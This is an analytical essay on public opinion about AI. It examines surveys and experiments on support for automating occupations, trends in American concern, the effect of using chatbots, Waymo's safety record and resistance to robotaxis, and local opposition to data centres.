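Asking people about their principles does not show how many other opponents would change their minds if AI performed better. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, asked whether weapons that kill without human control are morally unacceptable. It acknowledges that measuring opposition that depends on results would require questions that vary the weapons' performance, legality or harm to civilians.

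In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about the use of AI in 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Participants also rated how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in the job. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the method in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

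With AI as it was, the public supported automating 30% of occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, it supported automating 58%. A further 12% were off limits on principle. If all of those were among the occupations that never gained support, the 940 occupations divide as follows:

| Public view of automating the occupation | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Supported with AI as it was | 30% |
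| Supported only if AI is better and cheaper | 28% |
| Not supported even then, but not off limits | 30% |
| Off limits on principle | 12% |

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how well people think AI performs, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Of the 70% of occupations that the public did not want automated at first, automation gained public support in only two fifths when AI was better and cheaper (28 ÷ 70 = 0.4). People may have become less opposed to automating the rest, but principle and performance do not fully explain the opposition that remained. For instance, people may worry about unemployment, and better and cheaper AI would increase that worry.

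*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the study's abstract, lists the occupations that scored highest and lowest on a repugnance scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17 and transportation planners 2.38. The general pattern is believable, but the exact order is less so because each occupation received only about 25 of the 23,570 ratings, and a few unusual participants could move a job some way up or down the list.

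Occupations where the public resisted AI tended to pay more and to have more White and female workers. If that resistance slows automation, it will do less to protect people in low-paid jobs.

### How the two AI studies fit together

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that most opponents would not be moved by benefits, while Friis and Riley found that better performance nearly doubled the number of jobs people would automate. These results are compatible because one study describes opponents and the other describes the whole public. Suppose 100 people consider AI for a particular job. Thirty already support it, 25 would refuse it whatever its benefits, and 45 would support it if it did the job better than a person. When researchers ask them to imagine that it does, support rises from 30 to 75, and the same 25 still refuse.

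The studies also broadly agree about which uses people reject on principle. Most opposition to AI companions and legal AI did not depend on the consequences, and therapists and administrative law judges were among the jobs people most wanted to keep human. The single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found is consistent with the large differences between jobs. It helps explain why some people object to AI more than others, whereas the repugnance scores show which jobs people object to most on average. Someone who dislikes AI in every job can still object far more to an AI priest than to an AI filing clerk.

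People accept an imagined success much more easily than a demonstrated one. Friis and Riley told their participants that AI was better and cheaper, so the survey tested only whether participants thought this outweighed their objections. They did not have to notice the improvement, decide whether it was real or trust the company that announced it. In the example, if only two in five of the 45 persuadable people believed the real evidence, support would reach 48 instead of 75, short of a majority.

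Rating the same job twice in a row may also have inflated the change. The two questions differed only in how good the AI was, so participants could infer that this was supposed to affect their answers. They also did not have to watch anyone lose a job to the better AI, as they might if it existed.

On the other hand, a year of using a reliable AI system may persuade people more than a sentence about a hypothetical one.

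Friis and Riley released their paper in October 2025, and AI has become much more capable since then. Asking the public the paper's first question again, about today's AI, would show how much of the imagined gain in support has occurred.

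## Opinion of AI as its use has spread

Many Americans now use AI chatbots and can judge what the technology does for them, but the public's opinion of AI is worse than it was before chatbots became common.

Every year, Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results up to June 2026, when Pew questioned 3,488 adults. The last two columns give the share in each of two age groups who were more concerned than excited.

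| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

In 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By 2026 the ratio was nearly six to one (52% to 9%). Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when chatbots were new to most people. AI has become far more capable since then, and the national figures have hardly changed. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

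Pew's question has also changed. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. These harmless examples may have kept concern down that year, so the rise since 2021 could be somewhat overstated, but they can't explain why young adults have become more worried since 2023.

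Other pollsters date the decline differently. Gallup, working with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before Gallup (2026) recorded a decline. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%, so many of the new pessimists may have been undecided a year earlier. Quinnipiac's headline for the March results was that Americans' use of AI was increasing "while views on it sour". NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on three rounds of questions in 2025,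 also describes growing use at work and in private life.

### How the question affects the answer

Roser compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The table shows four of them.

| Survey | What people judged | Middle answer offered | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | AI in daily life | Yes | 52% | 9% |
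| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | Yes | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | AI in their own day-to-day life | No | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | AI's effect on society | No | 57% | 42% |

When people have to choose a side, the ratio of negative to positive answers is about 1.4 to 1 (Ipsos) or 1.6 to 1 (Quinnipiac), far below Pew's six to one. Many people who choose a middle answer when one is offered probably lean towards AI when they have to pick a side. Pew's ratio is therefore a good measure of how rare enthusiasm is, but it makes the public look more hostile than it is. Strong opinions are still mostly negative. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

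In a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults how likely various effects of AI's growth were. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, 54% that economic inequality would increase, and 33% that humans would go extinct.

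About the same share, 34%, saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier. This is surprisingly low for something chatbots already do for many people. But "a big chance" is an odd phrase for a benefit that already exists, and it may have discouraged some people from choosing that answer.

The extinction figure also depends on the question. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, and that seems right. But people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, which would explain why only 33% called the risk high.

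### Age, party and country

Young adults have become one of the most negative groups. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults from an online panel. Of those aged 18 to 25, 57% thought AI posed a high risk to society (either of the top two answers out of five), compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The age pattern is not the same for every question, though. In Pew's figures, the oldest group is still slightly more concerned than the youngest, at 59% against 55%.

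Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans seeing a high risk to society. A year later, in the Ipsos poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. The gap was even wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, but anyone can join YouGov's panel. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of only seven points.

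These polls used different questions, so they can't establish that the parties have moved apart. A growing split would not be surprising, though, since President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Views of childhood vaccines split by party only after politicians began to fight over vaccination.

Concern about AI was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). A more favourable view of AI does not necessarily mean less support for regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

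The countries differed more over what regulation should be for. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of imaginary policies and asked which they preferred. Across all seven countries, people chose policies that put safety first more often than policies that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there care more about economic growth driven by technology. That is plausible, but they did not test whether people in either country had gained more from AI than people elsewhere.

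### Risks to society and benefits to oneself

In the Ipsos poll, more Americans said AI was good for them personally (50%) than said it was good for society (42%). The gap appears in both parties. Among Democrats, 55% said AI was bad for them personally and 63% said it was bad for society. Among Republicans, 57% said it was good for them personally and 51% said it was good for society.

The gap is easy to exaggerate. It means that at least 8% of Americans think AI is good for them but not for society (50 − 42 = 8). The share could be higher if some people think AI is good for society but not for them, but most people may well give the same answer to both questions.

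Eom and colleagues asked about risk and benefit separately, which helps show where the gap comes from. The table shows the share of respondents who chose one of the top two of five answers.

| AI's effect on | High risk | High benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| The respondent personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

People expected about as much benefit for society as for themselves, but twice as many saw a high risk to society as to themselves. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on benefits from an older survey. In spring 2021, 45.2% of the 3,524 American adults surveyed thought AI would benefit them personally, and 44.8% thought it would benefit society.

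Some of the difference between the risk people see to society and the risk they see to themselves is logical. If AI puts a tenth of workers out of a job, society has a serious problem even though most workers keep their jobs. People may also be too confident that they will keep theirs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite research in which many American workers thought automation was more likely to affect other people's jobs than their own.

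### Whether using AI changes minds

People who know AI well tend to like it more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who were finishing a course on AI, most of whom worked in computing. On five-point scales, the students rated AI's benefit to themselves 1.04 points higher than the public did, and its benefit to society 0.82 points higher. But they supported government regulation about as much as the public did.

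This doesn't show that familiarity made the students favourable to AI, because people who already liked AI were more likely to take the course. The students were also younger, richer and more often male than the public, and all three traits are associated with a better opinion of AI. The same self-selection affects any comparison of users with non-users, as it did in the nanotechnology polls. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) looks for a link between AI use and attitudes to AI in a Pew survey, but acknowledges that a single survey cannot separate the effect of use on attitudes from the reverse.

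Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* reports that people surveyed before and after ChatGPT's release became more cautious overall about AI in healthcare. But those who had been undecided were more likely to end up seeing benefits if they had tried ChatGPT. They resemble the wait-and-see group for vaccines, although they too had chosen whether to try it.

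*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, and their positive and negative attitudes to it both weakened. Regular use may have made AI seem ordinary to them. With so few people and no comparison group, the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a trial run in Britain in July 2023. The participants were 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts, few of whom used it often. They were all asked to improve an email, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. About half, chosen at random, were encouraged to use ChatGPT, and the others had to work without it.

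Those who used it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. This is the best evidence that experiencing a benefit firsthand can improve people's opinion of AI and reduce their support for political limits on it.

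However, the trial measured opinions straight after the tasks, when people had just received help with half an hour of tedious work. Even if the effect lasted, it would be small compared with other influences on opinion. If half of a population started using AI and each new user became 8 points more likely to view it favourably, national opinion would improve by 4 points (0.5 × 8). In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in under a year. Use could therefore be improving opinion slightly while something else worsens it much more.

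Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, found a narrower effect. In April 2023 they randomly chose some of 220 people to talk briefly with a chatbot. Those people became less afraid of that chatbot and of familiar uses of AI, such as in medicine, but no more hopeful about what AI could do for society. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a change as small as the one in Britain.

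Longer use can change what people want AI for. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 people talked with an AI every day for 28 days. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with AI than with a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Participants were randomly assigned a topic or allowed to choose any topic, and the change was concentrated among those who discussed personal matters or had a free choice. This is evidence about willingness to use AI, not opinion of it, since a person can grow to like confiding in a chatbot and still think AI is bad for the country.

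In another experiment, in February 2023, about 1,500 American online workers learned that either an algorithm or a person had assigned them their next task. Days later, the two groups were equally willing to let algorithms make public decisions, such as who gets parole or food aid. It made no difference whether the algorithm had given them the better-paid task they wanted. Workers did, however, put less effort into tasks the algorithm assigned.

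### Reading about benefits and risks

The online workers' views did respond to information. They classified short comments by experts, and those who received mostly favourable comments about AI became slightly more supportive of its use in public decisions than those who received comments about fashion. The difference was still there several days later.

A larger experiment in May 2024 compared the effects of news about AI's benefits and news about its risks. Researchers gave about 3,000 American adults from an online panel a short definition of AI. Some also read an invented news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve diagnosis, work, public safety and education. Others read one on how it would harm the same areas. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read only the definition.

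| Rating | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before release | No clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article had at least twice the effect of the benefits article, much as the texts about risk did in the food and nuclear power experiments. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers selected participants. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but set no minimum time for people who read only the definition. If hasty readers liked AI more than careful ones did, removing them would make the benefits article look less effective than it was and the risks article more effective.

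Both articles described mainly what AI might do, so the experiment tested promised benefits. It also showed each person only one side. People who follow AI news will see both sides, and if the two effects added up, reading both articles would leave them more negative than before (0.24 − 0.67 = −0.43).

### Support for using AI and support for regulating it

The benefits article improved people's opinion of AI without reducing their wish for regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had found something similar in 2021. In their statistical model, people who saw more benefit in AI supported its use much more strongly, but perceived benefit was much less closely related to whether they wanted AI "carefully managed" or regulated by the government.

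Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less keen to use it, yet they were also less in favour of regulation. People with higher incomes saw more benefit for themselves but also wanted more regulation. The model assumes that seeing a benefit leads people to support AI and doesn't allow for support leading them to see a benefit, so its results are better evidence of correlation than of causation.

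Two later studies of regulation agree with this only in part. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more supportive of regulation. They did not test perceived benefit as a predictor, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that it matters little. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate. The second link is less informative than it sounds, since someone who calls a law too strict is already saying that they want less regulation. The two studies disagree on politics, because left–right ideology made no clear difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries.

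In the British trial, using ChatGPT reduced support for government limits, which seems to conflict with the finding from 2021. But it also made people less likely to see AI as a threat. If support for regulation depends mainly on perceived risk, a benefit can reduce that support only by making AI seem safer, as the affect heuristic predicts it will. Haslberger and colleagues did not test whether this explains the drop in support.

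Their participants also became more supportive of government retraining programmes after using ChatGPT. Haslberger and colleagues think people saw AI as useful to themselves but worried about what it would do to others. A person who comes to like AI may therefore want fewer limits on it but still want the government to do more about its effects.

### Why opinion has not improved

One possible explanation is that most people have not yet felt much benefit. Half of Americans call AI good for them personally, but only 3% call it extremely good. Many also seem not to have noticed how much it has improved. For several tasks, fewer people in Gallup's 2026 survey than in the previous year's said AI did better than humans, and more said it did about as well. The share who thought AI did better rose only for homework help, from 26% to 29%.

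This fits the British trial, where people who had just received useful help thought better of AI. It fits young adults less well. Their concern has risen fastest, even though most of them use chatbots and have had as much chance as anyone to discover the benefits. McClain and Park note that young adults are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. Their concern may have risen because they have felt harms as well as benefits from using chatbots.

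Another explanation is that people feel the benefits privately and see the harms as collective. The survey by Eom and colleagues supports only the part about harms. Twice as many people saw a high risk to society as saw one to themselves, but people rated the benefits the same for themselves and society. The explanation also accounts better for why opinion is negative than for why it has worsened. Only polls that asked about personal and social risks in the same words over several years could show whether the gap has grown.

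A third possibility is that people also see each display of ability as a threat. A system that diagnoses illness better than doctors do can help patients but also replace doctors. Under the threshold rule, if an advance raised perceived benefit and risk equally, someone who gives risk twice as much weight as benefit would become less willing to accept AI.

Many people see both promise and danger in AI's power. Eom and colleagues found that 65.9% agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity "push beyond its current limits", and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. At least a quarter agreed with both (65.9 + 59.4 − 100 = 25.3), although people who tend to agree with any statement would inflate that share.

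Fear of job losses has also grown as AI has improved. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the group whose overall concern grew most, it rose from 61% to 73%.

Some evidence also goes against the idea. Participants in the British trial saw for themselves what ChatGPT could do and became no more afraid of losing their jobs. The article on AI's benefits, which described more accurate diagnosis and more efficient work, made people more optimistic. Friis and Riley's participants supported automating more occupations when they imagined AI doing the work better. And in the year Americans' opinion of AI worsened, fewer of them said that it outperforms people, which one would not expect if they were reacting to greater ability.

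The British result may be out of date. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) warns that the result reflects mid-2023, when few workplaces relied on AI, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as the technology improves. People could also come to fear job losses because of employers' announcements or AI companies' warnings, even if no particular achievement had impressed them.

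Polls taken just before and just after a well-publicised success, such as a medical breakthrough or the proof of a famous theorem, would be a better test. They would need separate questions about benefits, risks and jobs, because a rise in both hope and fear could leave overall opinion unchanged. Pew asks its question only once a year, which is too infrequent for this.

Polls taken at a single time can at least show whether hope for scientific progress goes together with a wish for limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Americans were optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring, but still wanted to slow its development without stopping it.

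## Robotaxis and data centres: how opinion becomes a limit on AI

Many Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but their opinion limits AI only when voters, officials or courts act on it. They have started to act on robotaxis and data centres, two parts of AI that people encounter where they live. Robotaxis are self-driving taxis, and people in several American cities can try one for the price of a ride. Data centres are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. People who live nearby get the noise and new power lines, while most of the benefit goes to users and companies elsewhere.

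### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, dominates the American robotaxi market. By its own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58.

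These figures depend on several adjustments. Robotaxi companies must report every injury crash to federal regulators, but police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and leaves out motorways. The company concedes that no perfect comparison exists.

A more independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. The table compares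 the city results in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) with Waymo's own.

| City | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| All cities studied | −82% | −68% |

The two sources agree closely on injuries, with IIHS finding 81% fewer injury crashes overall. They differ most in San Francisco and Austin, partly because the IIHS column also counts crashes that only damaged vehicles. The IIHS figure for Austin comes from relatively few miles.

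Waymo's good safety record may not extend to robotaxis in general. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, but the distance its cars drove is unknown.

Passengers can't see most of the safety benefit in a few dozen rides. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, someone who travels 10,000 miles a year would be in one about every 27 years. At Waymo's rate of 0.67, it would be about every 149 years. But passengers can see that a robotaxi takes them where they want to go, and they can watch how it drives, while vaccines and fluoride offer nothing so easy to notice.

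### Riders and non-riders

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* reports a February 2026 survey in which 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Self-selection probably accounts for some of this gap.

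An older survey by the market research company JD Power (2024) gives a fairer comparison. It found that 76% of riders had confidence in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of the general public without that experience. Among non-riders who lived in cities with robotaxis, the figure was 34%. These people had seen the technology around but had not chosen to try it, so self-selection explains less of their 14-point lead. It may still explain some, because robotaxi companies could have started in cities where people already liked the idea.

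Many non-riders resemble the wait-and-see group for covid-19 vaccines. In another JD Power survey, 81% wanted to hear about other people's experiences before they rode in a driverless vehicle. Learning what the technology is seems to do less to build confidence. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while JD Power's index of confidence in it did not change.

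People who live near robotaxis do not necessarily trust them, either. Waymo opened to the public in Los Angeles in 2023, but MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had recently used a robotaxi service and that most doubted its safety. Opinion and use can also diverge, as they have for AI in general. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company declined in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose.

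### San Francisco before and after Cruise

In August 2023 a concert audience in San Francisco booed when the host thanked Waymo for its sponsorship. The Japan Times (2023) described the incidents behind the hostility. A fleet of driverless cars had frozen and blocked traffic, one car had got stuck in wet cement, another had crashed into a fire engine, and a vehicle had killed a small dog.

Two years later, most of the city's voters favoured allowing driverless cars to carry passengers on its roads. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls that asked about this.

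| San Francisco voters | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 44% | 67% |
| Oppose | 51% | 29% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours the technology, but the question was neutral and the change is far larger than the polls' margin of error. When asked for their reasons, 30% of supporters said the cars were safer than human drivers, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing services.

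The most serious incident happened between the two polls, on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Waymo kept its permits, but Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

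The polls can't show how the crash affected opinion, because the first was taken a few weeks before it and the second almost two years after. The low support in September 2023 reflected the smaller incidents. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) says that Cruise in particular had added to the scepticism, so the rise in support has at least two plausible causes: voters saw Waymo's cars work, and the company with the worst reputation left the streets. Similarly, after the contaminated polio vaccine of 1955, the public could blame one manufacturer and keep trusting the others.

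Waymo has since had failures of its own. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve the cars by hand in at least 63 cases. City supervisors held a hearing about the incident in March 2026.

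The blackout does not seem to have turned the city against robotaxis. In a *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters in May 2026, republished by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The 42% is not directly comparable with the earlier 67%, because the earlier polls offered no mixed answer. Progressives were the most sceptical group, with 30% against and 25% in favour. A former head of the city's transport agency linked their suspicion to the threat to jobs.

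*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that traffic jams on 4 July brought more criticism. Politicians responded by asking for rules instead of a ban. Later that month Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress, proposed that federal law require robotaxi companies to run live emergency hotlines and to respond quickly when emergency crews ask them to keep their cars out of an area. San Francisco's mayor backed him, according to GrowSF.

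People kept riding in driverless cars, taking 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which adds to traffic for everyone else.

### Where drivers have kept robotaxis out

By June 2026 Waymo operated in ten American cities, but not in New York. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, names the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions as the obstacles.

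An economic development bill in Massachusetts would have legalised services like Waymo, but the governor dropped that provision. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, attributes this to pressure from labour groups, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 of the state's drivers. In October 2026, drivers' unions and other groups also warned a council committee in Cambridge, near Boston, about lost income and unsafe cars (Petersen (2026), in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

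*Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reported in November that a pilot programme under consideration by Illinois lawmakers had made no progress and that ride-hailing drivers feared for their jobs. Waymo's cars were already mapping Chicago's streets.

Competitors can join the resistance for their own reasons. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, argues that Uber sided with the union because of the threat from Waymo, not out of concern for workers. Juma's history of technology would lead us to expect this kind of alliance. Dairy farmers similarly called margarine unhealthy.

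A better safety record addresses only some of these opponents' objections. It is good evidence against the claim that robotaxis injure people, but it doesn't address cars blocking ambulances or drivers expecting to lose work. The better robotaxis become, the more fares they will take, so a benefit to passengers can give drivers a stronger reason to resist.

In California, opponents have had less success because state agencies license robotaxis and cities cannot refuse them. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported that Waymo received final approval for San Diego in August 2026. The city council called for more safeguards a month later, after driverless taxis had obstructed emergency crews in San Diego or elsewhere, but Waymo already had its permit (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

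### Data centres and their neighbours

Unlike robotaxis, data centres have no passengers whom a good experience could win over. In the October 2026 poll described by ABC News, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Half said AI was good for them personally, so at least about 16% must hold that view and still oppose new data centres (50 + 66 − 100 = 16).

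Gradient Flow, a newsletter about AI, describes why neighbours object to data centres. One complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is about two miles long. People nearby hear constant humming, and they worry that they will pay for new power lines through their electricity bills and that the company will use up local water. The worry about water is often exaggerated, since many newer centres recycle their cooling water.

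These local costs can't explain all of the opposition, because most Americans don't live near a proposed site. Gradient Flow interprets opposition to data centres as a broader objection to a few companies imposing AI on everyone without asking. That is plausible, but people may also expect data centres anywhere on their electricity grid to raise their bills, a practical objection that has little to do with AI.

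On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order that paused data centre construction for a year. The order made New York the first state to enforce a moratorium, according to a WIRED post carried by Drudge Retort's *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026). Opponents did not have to win over a majority of the legislature, because a governor can issue an executive order alone.

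### Jobs, tax revenue and cheaper power

Data centre developers can offer a town a great deal. According to Gradient Flow, Microsoft's 2026 property taxes in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would come to about $19.6 million, or about $700 for each of the village's roughly 28,000 residents. A typical project also provides about 500 well-paid construction jobs for two to six years, though few permanent ones.

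Mount Pleasant shows that a local government will accept a data centre that pays this well, but not that the money changed opponents' minds. Clear cases of an offer turning a refusal into an approval are hard to find. In one township, officials voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not afford to keep fighting. The settlement may have included money for schools and services, but the lawsuit did more than the offer to change the outcome.

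Residents often don't believe the offers. Wisconsin gave large subsidies to the manufacturer Foxconn, which promised 13,000 jobs but created closer to 1,000, and people there judge new promises by that one. Some local officials signed agreements that barred them from naming the developer or saying how much electricity the project would need. Gradient Flow argues that in those circumstances a bigger payment can look like an attempt to buy consent. Residents also distrust promises to hold down household electricity bills, especially where utilities have raised rates several times.

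Tax breaks weaken the promise that data centres will bring in tax revenue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented hearing there was no money for schools while the state gave billions to data centres.

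Gradient Flow's evidence comes largely from Wisconsin and is more commentary than research. It fits what happened with fluoridation and GM crops, though, where people discounted good news from sources they distrusted. Developers' offers would probably win more support if they were enforceable. If a contract made the developer pay for every new power line, residents would have to trust the courts to enforce it rather than trust the company to keep a promise.

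### From an opinion to a limit

Most opinions never affect policy, because the people who hold them have other things to vote on. Suppose two-thirds of a town's voters oppose a data centre and one-third support it. If nobody would switch their vote over it, the council can ignore them all. But if one in ten opponents and one in fifty supporters would switch their vote, a councillor who approves the project loses nearly 7% of the electorate and gains less than 1%, even though the balance of opinion is the same.

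Organised groups also have more influence than their size alone would give them. If robotaxis cost each of the 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts $10,000 a year and saved three million passengers $300 each, the passengers would gain $900 million in total and the drivers would lose $700 million. (Only the number of drivers is real.) Yet hardly anyone would spend an evening at a public hearing to save $300, while a driver would do so to avoid losing $10,000, and a union can bring hundreds of drivers.

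Data centres lack even a scattered group of supporters like this. Gradient Flow points out that car factories have workers and suppliers to defend them, and solar farms have environmentalists, while the main defenders of data centres are utilities, developers and AI companies. People who use chatbots depend on data centres, but not on any particular one, so they have no reason to turn up when a town considers a proposal to build one. Opponents come from across the political spectrum and include environmentalists, social conservatives and people worried about AI safety.

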